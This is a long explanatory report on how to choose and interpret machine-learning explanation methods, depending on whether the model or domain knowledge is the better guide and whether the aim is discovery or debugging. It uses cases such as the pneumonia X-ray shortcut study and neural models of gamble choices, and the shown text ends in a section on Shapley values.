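# Choosing an Explanation Method by Trust in the Model and by Goal

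## What explanation methods explain

An explanation method is a procedure that describes what a trained machine-learning model computes, or why it gave a particular output. People need these methods because modern models such as neural networks compute predictions from their inputs using many fitted numbers, often millions, and a single one usually has no meaning that a person could state. The field that develops the methods is called interpretable machine learning or explainable AI. Some people use the methods to learn about the subject that the model predicts, and others use them to find out what is wrong with the model. Both groups often run the same calculation, and they can have good reason to draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

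In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles and trained a neural network on them with no psychological theory built in. On unseen pairs, the network agreed with the majority choice 84.8% of the time. Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people distort payoffs and probabilities, reached 82.3% even with its curves fitted freely to the same data. The network did better largely because it captured how the value people place on one gamble depends on what the other offers, which prospect theory leaves out. The researchers took this as a gap in the theory and went on to build a better one. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a network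 trained on over 90,000 decisions in strategic games predicted people's moves better than the leading theories did.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On new X-rays from the same systems, it scored an AUC of 0.931. (The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it; 0.5 is guessing.) But pneumonia was far more common in one system than in the other, and ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without looking at the images, already scored 0.861. The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital. It was almost always right about these two systems, and its heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The pneumonia network probably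 also used some mark of the hospital, though not necessarily the tokens, and its AUC fell to 0.815 at a third hospital system. A signal that predicts the label in the training data, but not for the right reason, is called a shortcut.

Suppose the same software ranks the inputs of both models by importance, and each ranking has an input near the top that plays no role in textbook accounts. In one it is the rival gamble's payoffs, and in the other it is the corner of the image. The two displays would look alike, but a psychologist could reasonably treat the payoffs as a lead to follow up, and a radiologist could reasonably treat the corner as a fault. They would base these judgments on what they know about choice, pneumonia and where the data came from, not on anything in the displays.

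### The model, the data and the world

In the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, Molnar describes modelling as a series of layers: the world, the data recorded from it, the model trained on the data, and the explanation. A claim drawn from an explanation can therefore be about the model, the data or the world, and each step down towards the world needs a further assumption.

A claim about the model needs only a faithful explanation, one that correctly describes what the model computes, even if it seems implausible. For example, anyone with access to a network can test the claim "This network's output rises when the corner of the image is bright" by changing the corner. Faithfulness is not guaranteed, because many explanations are approximations. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) points out that a poor secondary analysis of a good model still yields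 wrong discoveries.

The step from model to data is the subject of Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*. "Data" here means the whole population of cases from which the recorded ones come. If a model's training penalises squared errors, the best possible model predicts the average outcome for every combination of inputs:

m(x) = E[Y | X = x]

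A real model only approximates m. What it shows about the population is right to the extent that it comes close to m, and only for questions that m could answer in the first place. Their worked example uses records of Portuguese school students. A straight line that predicts the mathematics grade from the Portuguese grade has a mean squared error of 16.0; a neural network with all the recorded attributes brings it down to 8.9. The network has no single coefficient for the Portuguese grade, but the relation can still be recovered from it by averaging its predictions over students who have a given Portuguese grade X_p:

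E[Y | X_p] = E[m(X) | X_p]

The average has to include only realistic students, but many explanation methods shuffle one input without regard to the others. They therefore query the model on combinations that never occur, such as a toddler's age with an adult's height. This is acceptable for learning how the model behaves, but it can badly mislead someone who wants to learn about the population. The estimate also has sampling error, both from the data that trained the model and from the data used to query it. In the example, the error bands are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20 and very wide outside that range, where there are few students. Even these bands are valid only if the training procedure gets m right on average, which nobody can check.

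Drawing conclusions about the world from the data requires two more assumptions. The first is that the recorded variables represent what the researcher cares about. A grade, for example, is a proxy for language skill, and teachers grade inconsistently. The second is that the associations in the data are causal. An ordinary predictive model learns associations, so it cannot by itself show whether tutoring in Portuguese would raise mathematics grades. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives an example of how fragile a causal reading is. In a simple linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

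However, a standard plot of the model's average response to an input does estimate that input's causal effect on the outcome when the other inputs account for every common cause of the two and include none of the input's effects. Judging whether these conditions hold requires domain knowledge, meaning what a field already accepts as true independently of the model.

An association can also hold in every hospital and still be useless. Zech and colleagues mention the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube could pass many tests but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

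### The families of methods

The simplest way to explain a model is to train a glass-box model, such as a short rule list or a sum of one-variable curves, which needs no further explanation because the trained predictor is also its own description. Such a model is easy to debug and to discuss with experts. It has a weakness as a tool for learning about the world, which Molnar stresses. Several models of similar accuracy can fit the same data but describe it quite differently, and it is then unclear which to believe.

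Everything else is post hoc explanation, computed after training for a model that cannot be read directly. Feature attribution takes a model, usually one particular input, and some baseline, and returns a number for each part of the input that represents its share in the output. The best-known version is Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. For images, the result is often a heat map. A counterfactual method takes the same model and input, a desired output, and a way to score how large or difficult each change is. It returns an altered input that gets the desired output with as low a total score as possible. For a refused loan, that might be the same application with a higher income.

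Concept methods examine a network's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier that uses examples labelled for a named concept to measure how well the concept can be read from that activity. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) warn that a successful probe shows the information is present, not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It represents the activity using a few features from a large learned dictionary, and a person then has to work out what those features mean.

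The last family fits a simpler model to a complex one. The complex model's predictions go in, and a short formula, a tree or a small theory comes out, valid either everywhere or only near one case. Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, did this with psychological models. They trained a network on people's choices among four options with uncertain rewards, found it more accurate than two explicit theories, and then used explicit theories to characterise what the network was doing. (Some methods trace a prediction to influential training examples instead, which is handy for finding mislabelled data.)

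### What is trusted, and what for

Any of these families can be used for discovery (using a model to learn something about the world that the field did not know) or for debugging (using explanations to find, and then repair, faults in a model or its data). Which method to choose and how to read its result depend on whether the model or the domain knowledge is the better guide, and on whether the aim is discovery or debugging. Freiesleben and colleagues link these two questions. In their account, an auditor is sceptical of the model and has some outside standard to judge it by, while a scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn from it. These are the usual pairings, but other combinations are possible, as the table shows.

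| The better guide | Aim: discovery | Aim: debugging |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Treat its disagreements with theory as leads, and correct the theory (the gambles) | Suspect the data, and recheck labels that the model confidently contradicts |
| Domain knowledge | Build the established facts into the model, then look at what they leave unexplained | Treat disagreements as possible shortcuts, and repair the model or its data (the X-rays) |
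| Both | Find where the two part ways, and settle the point with a new experiment | Use their agreement as a routine check, and look into any departure |
| Neither | Draw no conclusion about the world yet; collect better data | Test the model on data from another source before taking comfort from any explanation |

The bottom two rows are easy to get wrong. When both guides are good and they agree, Gambhir and colleagues note that the agreement shows only that the model is consistent with prior expectations. When neither is good, a faithful explanation still describes the model correctly, but there is nothing to judge the description against.

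When a model's result conflicts with accepted theory, researchers can explain almost any disagreement in hindsight as either a fault in the model or a discovery. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a physicist before the 1920s whose software fits gravitational data and returns Newton's formula plus a small extra term. The physicist could blame the software's bias toward certain formulas, trust the model less, or conclude that Newton's theory is incomplete. Gambhir and colleagues advise deciding in advance which findings would count as a fault and which as a discovery, much as experimenters fix their analysis before they look at the data.

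"Trust in the model" is also used narrowly here, to mean confidence, based on evidence, that the model's predictions reflect real regularities in the population of interest. That evidence always bears on some claims and not others. Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime rates to allocate police. Someone may trust its forecasts but not trust it to account for racial bias in the training data or for its own part in the over-policing of some neighbourhoods. The school-grades network deserves trust for middling students but very little for those at the extremes. The gamble network deserves trust for choices made online because its data came from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* notes that an earlier collection came from university laboratories instead. One model can therefore belong in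 different rows of the table for different claims, and it can change rows over time. Freiesleben and colleagues hold that a scientist should debug a model through several rounds of auditing and improvement before using it for discovery.

### How the field came to sort methods by purpose

For years, papers called their models interpretable without saying what for. Lipton criticised this in an early and influential essay, arguing that people ask for an interpretation when the score a model was trained to maximise does not capture what they want from it. Lipton separates five things they may want. The first is trust. If trust means only confidence that the model is accurate, an accuracy test provides it and interpretation adds nothing. It may instead mean being comfortable with handing over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong and whether a human would have got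 them right. The second is causality, or at least hypotheses about causes that scientists can test. The third is transferability, the hope that a model will keep working when conditions change, including when people game it, as borrowers do when they ask for higher credit limits to improve their credit scores. The fourth is informativeness, where the model helps a human decide, for instance by pointing to similar past patients. The fifth is fairness. Causality and informativeness sit mostly on the discovery side of the table, and transferability and fairness mostly on the debugging side.

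Lipton also distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from it. He doubted the common view that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to understand than a small neural network.

Later work examined what different users need from explanations. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found that needs differed among the builders, "breakers" and consumers of models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, listed what methods compute and what users hope for, and found few established links between the two. They suggest treating each method like a heart monitor, which helps diagnose particular complaints but doesn't measure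 general health. For example, "debug this object detector" is too vague a goal to test a method on, but "Does it report a tennis racket because it sees a person?" is specific enough. Allen and colleagues considered methods used for discovery and sorted them by the kind of finding they produce. For that purpose, they see no general reason to prefer glass-box models to post hoc explanation, provided the result is accurate.

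In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose the most demanding version of this idea, which is to judge research on explanations by the decisions it makes possible. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide people toward a goal outside interpretability, through actions they would not have taken otherwise. They grade work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested that the action helps. Explanation methods should be compared with the ordinary alternatives as well as with each other. This standard is hard to meet. On AxBench, a benchmark they cite, plain prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering language models.

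They also want authors to name their audience. A developer can use an analysis of individual training examples, a clinician needs reasons stated in clinical terms, and an auditor needs a summary of the whole system. Their success stories, which fall on both sides of the table, are methods that trace errors to mislabelled training examples and an analysis of the chess program AlphaZero that produced new concepts that grandmasters could learn.

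Orgad and colleagues address an objection they attribute to the computer scientist David Bau, that curiosity should lead because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. They accept that exploratory work has value and ask only that the field keep track of what comes of it. That seems a fair answer for research in general, but someone choosing a method for a particular model is in a different position, and the case for a strict test is strong for debugging. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets out such a test: a claim to have found the internal cause of a fault should name a stable component, predict what will happen when someone alters it, and state beforehand what would count as failure. The paper argues that many current accounts of networks' inner workings do not meet that standard.

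## Judging the model and the existing knowledge first

Before running an explanation method, a researcher needs to know whether the model or the field's existing knowledge is the better guide. Most of the evidence on this comes from ordinary tests that don't involve explanations.

### Accuracy, and how much accuracy was possible

The first check is held-out accuracy, the model's score on cases that the researchers kept out of training. Researchers can learn little about the subject from a model with a low score. A high score is harder to interpret, and researchers need to compare it with the score of a very simple alternative and the best score that any model could have reached.

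*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes a network trained in 2018 to predict where aftershocks follow a large earthquake. Its AUC was 0.85, against 0.583 for the best available theory. The network had 13,451 adjustable numbers, according to *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019). But *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network* (Mignan and Broccardo, 2019) reported similar results from a single artificial neuron, which is a weighted sum of the inputs passed through a fixed curve. There was still reason to revise the theory, which remained poor, but no longer any reason to puzzle over a deep network, because a model that anyone could read predicted about as well. In the pneumonia study, too, the most informative result came from a trivial baseline, which ranked X-rays by hospital alone. Zech and colleagues computed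 it only after outside reviewers had looked at their analysis.

The best reachable score is the noise ceiling, the accuracy of a perfect model given the randomness in the data. For squared errors, the expected error of a model f splits into two parts, where m(X) is again the average outcome for cases with inputs X:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(m(X) − f(X))²] + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first part comes from flaws in the model, so better modelling can shrink it. The second is the spread of outcomes among cases with identical inputs, which no model can reduce. The same holds for yes-or-no predictions. If 70% of people accept a gamble and the model has no information about them individually, it can predict at most 70% of their choices correctly.

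Suppose a theory predicts 66% of choices and a network predicts 69%. If the highest achievable accuracy, or ceiling, is 70%, the network has found most of what the theory misses, and its disagreements with the theory deserve attention. If the ceiling is 90%, both miss a great deal, and the network is a poor guide to what the theory lacks. Psychologists can estimate the ceiling by asking people the same question twice, or by checking how well the choices of half the participants predict those of the other half. A network can be a better guide than the raw responses when its error is smaller than their sampling noise. Estimating the ceiling is harder in medicine because each patient has one outcome, though several doctors can label the same image.

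The ceiling on a model's performance depends on its inputs. As Zech and colleagues point out, doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and history as well as the X-ray. A network that receives only the image therefore has a lower ceiling than a doctor with the whole chart. If a model scores above a carefully estimated ceiling, some input has probably leaked the answer.

### Transfer tests

Held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks. A transfer test, usually called external validation in medicine, runs the model on data from another source. The pneumonia study is a good historical example because it tested every combination of sources, except that it trained no pneumonia network on the Indiana X-rays. The AUCs below come from the 2018 preprint by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological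 deep learning models*. NIH is the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health, and Mount Sinai is a New York hospital.

| Training X-rays | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In the bottom row, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled X-rays, but only 0.733 and 0.805 within each hospital. Pooling raised the score because the network could rank X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images had a pneumonia label, above those from NIH, where 1.2% did. In Indiana it scored 0.815, at least as well as within either training hospital, so the drop from 0.931 shows that the pooled score overstated its skill, not that it read Indiana's X-rays unusually badly. (Indiana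 had just 39 positive cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.) Scoring each site separately reveals this kind of inflation without a third hospital, and *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing medical AI, also recommends it.

Zech and colleagues then tested their suspicion directly. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the cases were split differently between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 on Indiana. As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network's score rose on X-rays from the two hospitals and fell on those from Indiana.

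A hospital that builds a model only for its own use still has this problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one department stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

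The AUC measures only ranking, so a transfer test should also check calibration, meaning whether a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to about 20 cases in 100. Zech and colleagues summarised calibration by a slope, which should be 1 but ranged from 0.047 to 10.4 between hospitals.

More recent models still have this problem. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, a meta-analysis with data up to 2026, covers models that predict from scans whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour. Average sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model catches, was 0.77 in internal tests and 0.73 in external ones, a small difference well within the error margins. More worryingly, AUCs rose slightly in internal tests between 2019 and 2026 but fell in external ones. The difference can also be much larger for a single product. *From Algorithm to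 Bedside* reports that a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals had installed had an AUC of 0.63 at one large academic centre and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis there.

Many developers never test their model on outside data. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease, and 21 of them did this test. Another 136 had no clearly independent test set, so explaining most of these models would be premature.

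A transfer test cannot expose a shortcut that exists everywhere, such as the chest tubes mentioned earlier. Scores can also change for ordinary reasons. For example, a model may do better on an outside test set simply because a doctor picked clear cases for it and labelled them by hand.

### Labels

Accuracy and transfer both compare the model's predictions with labels, which may be wrong. At Mount Sinai, software assigned the labels by reading radiologists' reports. Zech and colleagues checked the software against 122 reports labelled by people. It marked 41 as pneumonia, 7 of them wrongly, and missed 7 real cases.

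The labels also meant different things across sites. The Mount Sinai software counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites, and radiologists differ in how readily they mention it. Some of the large difference in pneumonia rates may therefore come from how radiologists write reports. A network that learns a hospital's reporting habits has learned a real pattern in the data, but the pattern is unrelated to the patients' lungs.

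Before explaining anything, it is worth having experts relabel a random sample and a second sample of cases where the model confidently disagrees with the label. If the experts agree with the model's predictions in the second sample, the fault is in the labels.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and the outcome is twice their common value. Three models fit perfectly:

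f₁ = 2x₁  f₂ = 2x₂  f₃ = x₁ + x₂

No held-out case from the same source can distinguish the three models, but their faithful explanations differ. An explanation of f₁ attributes the output entirely to x₁, an explanation of f₂ attributes none of it to x₁, and an explanation of f₃ divides it equally between x₁ and x₂. If x₁ is a shadow on the lung and x₂ is a mark of the hospital, the models will also behave very differently at a hospital that uses another mark.

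Real networks have this problem in a milder form. Training starts from random numbers and often yields many models with the same test score. Duede (2022) notes in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that researchers tend to treat such models as interchangeable, though they can behave very differently in use. Rare cases make the problem worse, because in many fields extreme events are more common than a bell curve would suggest, and a test set can contain only a few of the possible ones.

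To check this, researchers can train the model several times, with different random starts and preferably different designs, and run the same explanation method on each version that scores about equally well. If the explanations disagree, the next step depends on the goal. A hospital deploys one particular model, so a faithful explanation of that model is useful even if the other versions work differently. A psychologist who wants to learn about people can use only what the models share, and needs data in which x₁ and x₂ do not vary together to resolve the disagreements. Agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because models trained on the same data can all learn the same shortcut.

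### How good is the existing knowledge?

Domain knowledge deserves the same suspicion as the model. Researchers can sometimes score it on the same test, as with the aftershock theory, which had an AUC of 0.583. A theory that does little better than guessing is not grounds for overruling an accurate model. More often, the knowledge consists of experts' expectations. It then helps to ask several experts separately, before they see any explanation, which inputs should matter and in which direction. If the experts disagree with one another, the model's disagreement with one of them is not evidence of a fault.

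Agreement among experts may still rest on an association. A doctor may know that patients with some feature usually do well without knowing whether the feature protects them or just leads to faster treatment. This was the problem with a model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Even firm causal knowledge can mislead when nobody knows the mechanism. Boge and Mosig (2025) give the example of scurvy in *Put it to the Test*. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in an eighteenth-century trial that lemons cure it, and the British navy began issuing them daily in 1797. For more than a century afterwards, the cure sometimes failed because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The identification of vitamin C in the 1930s explained the failures. Before then, people had good evidence that lemons cure scurvy,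 but they couldn't reliably judge whether a new batch of juice would work.

The knowledge must also be relevant to the decision that the model will inform. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, and all of Indiana's came from outpatients. What a doctor knows from one group may be of little use in the other. Gambhir and colleagues give an example from particle physics, where researchers work hard to improve classifiers that label sprays of particles. The labels are only a step towards measuring some physical quantity, and much of the apparent improvement disappears by the time of that measurement. Expert knowledge of what makes a good label would be irrelevant there.

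### Whether an opaque model can support understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether a model that passes all these checks but is impossible to interpret can help scientists understand anything in the world.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model can help us understand something even if we don't know the model's inner workings. She says the obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it represents. She starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he first ran with coins on a checkerboard. Each coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type, and the board ends up segregated. The model shows how mild preferences alone could produce segregation, and nobody needs to know how a computer version works inside to see this. Whether it explains real cities depends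 on evidence about why people move, which researchers gathered only years later.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding, at least for the mostly white patients in its training data. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts many diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its makers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs of each of two men, one gay and one straight, it identified the gay man 91% of the time. Its makers took this as support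 for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose, and other evidence counts against the theory. Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity accounts for the difference in what we can learn from the three networks.

Boge and Mosig accept that a model needs such evidence but doubt that it is enough. Their example, AlphaFold2, predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences and has an enormous amount of good data behind it, but it does not explain why proteins fold that way. To find the reasons, Boge and Mosig argue, scientists need explanation methods and must treat the results as hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, also thinks that Sullivan promises too much. Jensen argues that a good predictive model already has a firm empirical link to its subject, but that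 the causal mechanism behind the associations it has found is still missing. Jensen calls this "mechanism uncertainty".

Part of this dispute is about the word "understanding". Someone who knows which moles are dangerous understands something, but less than someone who also knows why. The disagreement affects what evidence to collect next. A researcher who follows Sullivan might gather more evidence that the model's patterns hold in the world, while one who follows Jensen might run an experiment on causes. Jensen's advice seems better for a psychologist correcting a theory of choice, since the theory is supposed to predict what would happen if the gambles changed.

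Duede avoids the question by separating how scientists find an idea from how they justify it. In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected that the geometry of knots was connected to an algebraic quantity, the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input, found that three inputs mattered most, and guessed a formula. Specially constructed knots disproved the first guess, so the mathematicians refined it and finally proved a theorem. The proof does not mention the network, so Duede holds that the network's opacity cannot weaken it.

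This argument is convincing, but it depends on having an independent way to justify the idea, such as proof in mathematics or experiments in psychology. A hospital that acts on a network's output to treat a patient has neither, and Duede agrees that opacity is a serious problem there. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* he adds that a good record on held-out data is not enough justification by itself, for the reasons given above about equally accurate models.

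Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, is similarly tolerant of imperfect explanations. Oh argues that science has always used simplifications, and that an approximate explanation is worth using if it leads to a hypothesis that survives testing. This is a reply to critics who object that post hoc explanations only approximate the model and are sometimes badly wrong. The argument assumes that the model already approximates the phenomenon well. It is also much stronger for discovery than for debugging, where an explanation that misdescribes the model can lead people to repair the wrong part.

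### The case for using no explanation method

Duede's cases support a more radical conclusion, that discovery can do without explanations of the model. The aftershock researchers compared their network's map of likely aftershocks with maps of known physical quantities, without looking inside the network, and found three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Duede points out that even in the knot case, the mathematicians could have retrained the network on different subsets of inputs to see which ones it needed. Boge and Mosig describe particle physicists doing something similar. Giving a network extra quantities computed from physical laws hardly improved its performance, but removing that information from the data ruined it, so the network must have been computing the quantities itself.

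Researchers can also debug a model without an explanation method. Zech and colleagues based their criticism of the pneumonia network almost entirely on test scores. They used heat maps only to illustrate what a network could use to recognise the hospital.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, turns this into a general argument. Trusting a model means expecting it to succeed at a specified task, on specified kinds of data, by a specified standard, so the decision to trust it depends on how probable success is, given all the evidence about its behaviour. People can gather that evidence by running the model on any inputs they like, without knowing how it works. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines in this way. Shen concludes that being able to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. Explanations also have drawbacks, since someone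 has to decide whether to trust them, and insisting on a transparent model may mean accepting a weaker one.

Shen concedes that explanations can reduce the amount of data needed and can help when people cannot specify in advance everything they want from a model. The second exception applies to much of medicine. A test finds only the faults that somebody thought to look for, and at first nobody thought to look for reversed black and white. It is sensible to use explanations to suggest tests, and then to judge the model by the tests. A team that already knows which tests it needs can skip the explanation. According to Gambhir and colleagues, a team can also skip most of the explanation when the model is just a fast substitute for a calculation that people already understand, provided the team checks where the substitute fails.

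### Deciding beforehand what a result will mean

A team that does want an explanation should first write down what it will do with it. Gambhir and colleagues call this intervention planning. Besides separating faults from discoveries in advance, the team states what would make it trust the model more or less, and what would lead it to change or discard the model. The plan also covers unsurprising results, since a bug can produce the expected answer. It specifies how precise the explanation has to be, because a rough ranking is no use to a team that would act only on an exact importance score. If no possible result would change what the team does, it should ask why it wants the explanation.

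A plan for the two models from the start of the report might look like this (the entries are illustrative):

| Verdict | Network for gambles | Network for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | A dependency vanishes on retraining, or involves the order of the questions: fix the data or the training | Covering the corners of the image changes the score: remove the markers and retrain |
| Confirmation | The dependencies that experts listed appear, and hold in data from another source: keep the theory's account of them | The score depends on the lung areas that radiologists listed, and accuracy holds at an outside hospital: go on to the next stage of testing |
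| Discovery | An unlisted dependency survives retraining and new data: run an experiment | An unlisted dependency survives the same checks: study it, and leave patient care unchanged for now |

Now imagine a psychologist who has no such plan and believes that people compare gambles with each other. The network turns out to rely on the rival gamble's payoffs, which looks like a discovery. If it had relied on the position of the gambles on the screen, the psychologist would probably have called that an artefact and trained the network again. Both judgments may be right. But if a welcome result gets one check and an unwelcome one gets five, artefacts that fit the researcher's beliefs will survive more often than true findings that contradict them. This can happen even when the researcher is honest, because there is nearly always a reasonable argument for one more check or for stopping.

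### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how much the checks can achieve. Suppose that 5% of the surprising dependencies that explanation methods turn up are real and the rest are artefacts. A transfer test passes 90% of the real ones and 20% of the artefacts. An independent experiment then passes 80% of the real ones and 5% of the artefacts. For 1,000 surprising dependencies:

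| Stage | Real | Artefacts | Probability that a survivor is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After the transfer test | 45 | 190 | 45 / 235 ≈ 19% |
| After the experiment | 36 | 9.5 | 36 / 45.5 ≈ 79% |

Most findings that pass the transfer test are still false, because there were so many artefacts to begin with. The test is mainly useful for saving money, since the researchers now need 235 experiments instead of 1,000. However, the two tests together discard 14 of the 50 real findings.

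The final probability depends heavily on the starting one. If 20% of surprises were real, the same two tests would bring the probability to about 95%. If only 1% were real, they would bring it to about 42%. The starting figure should reflect the quality of domain knowledge. In a field with well-tested theories, a result that contradicts them is more likely to be an artefact, so it needs more evidence. Surprises should be common in a field where the best theory barely beats guessing.

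The experiment also needs to be independent. Suppose it recruits the same kind of online participants through the same website, so that half of the artefacts that passed the transfer test also pass the experiment. The final probability that a dependency is real is then 36 / 131, or about 27%. Setting the pass mark after seeing the result similarly weakens the evidence. If a lenient reading of the transfer test lets through 95% of the real dependencies and 60% of the artefacts, the probability rises only from 5% to about 8%.

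How high the probability needs to be depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a dependency is real, G the net gain from acting on it if it is, and L the loss if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when

pG > (1 − p)L, which means p > L / (G + L)

Suppose a psychologist is deciding whether to run an experiment on the dependency. The experiment wastes one unit of effort if the dependency is an artefact and gains nine units beyond the effort spent if it is real. It is therefore worth running if the probability that the dependency is real exceeds 1/10. The 19% probability after the transfer test is enough, even though the dependency is probably an artefact. Now suppose a hospital is deciding whether to deploy a model that relies on the dependency. If deployment gains one unit when the dependency is real and missed diagnoses do 20 units of harm when it is not, the probability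 must exceed 20/21, or about 95%. Even the 79% after both tests is well below that.

In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (2022), Sullivan argues that when errors would be more serious, a model needs stronger external validation and more transparency. The hospital could next run a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions for current patients but the doctors do not see them. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends this as a stage between tests on old records and use at the bedside. It also recommends matching the amount of validation to where and how a hospital plans to use the model. If a silent trial passed 90% of real dependencies and 10% of artefacts, and was independent of the earlier tests, a pass would raise the probability that the dependency is real from 79%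 to about 97%.

The same stakes make it worthwhile for the hospital to check a dependency even when an artefact is unlikely. If catching an artefact avoids a harm 20 times as great as the burden of checking, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of an artefact is above 5%. The hospital also needs to repeat the check. *From bedside to bench* warns that no clinical tool is ever fully validated, because patients and treatments change, so a dependency that was safe to rely on when the hospital installed the model may not be safe a few years later.

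## Attributing a prediction to its inputs

A team that decides it needs an explanation often begins with feature attribution. The usual tool is SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP applies the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, to a model's predictions. The Shapley value leaves one choice open, and someone debugging a model should usually choose differently from someone looking for discoveries.

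### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for players who earn a payoff together to divide it. In a model, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the output f(x) for one case and the model's average output. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the inputs in the set S are known. Now add the inputs one at a time and credit each with the change in v when it joins. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all M! orders of the M inputs:

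φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

Here R is an ordering of the inputs, and S_R is the set of inputs that come before i in R. The values attributed to all the inputs add up to f(x) minus the average output.

The Shapley value is the only way to divide the whole payoff that meets three conditions (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*). Inputs that always contribute equally get equal credit, an input that never contributes gets none, and if two games are added together, each input's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games.

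### What to assume about the missing inputs

A trained model needs a value for every input, so computing v(S) means putting something in place of the inputs outside S. There are two main options:

Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
Observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and the person in question is two metres tall. When weight is missing, the interventional version averages the output over everybody's weights, which breaks the correlation between height and weight. The observational version keeps the correlation by averaging over the weights of people who are two metres tall. (Many papers call the two versions marginal and conditional.)

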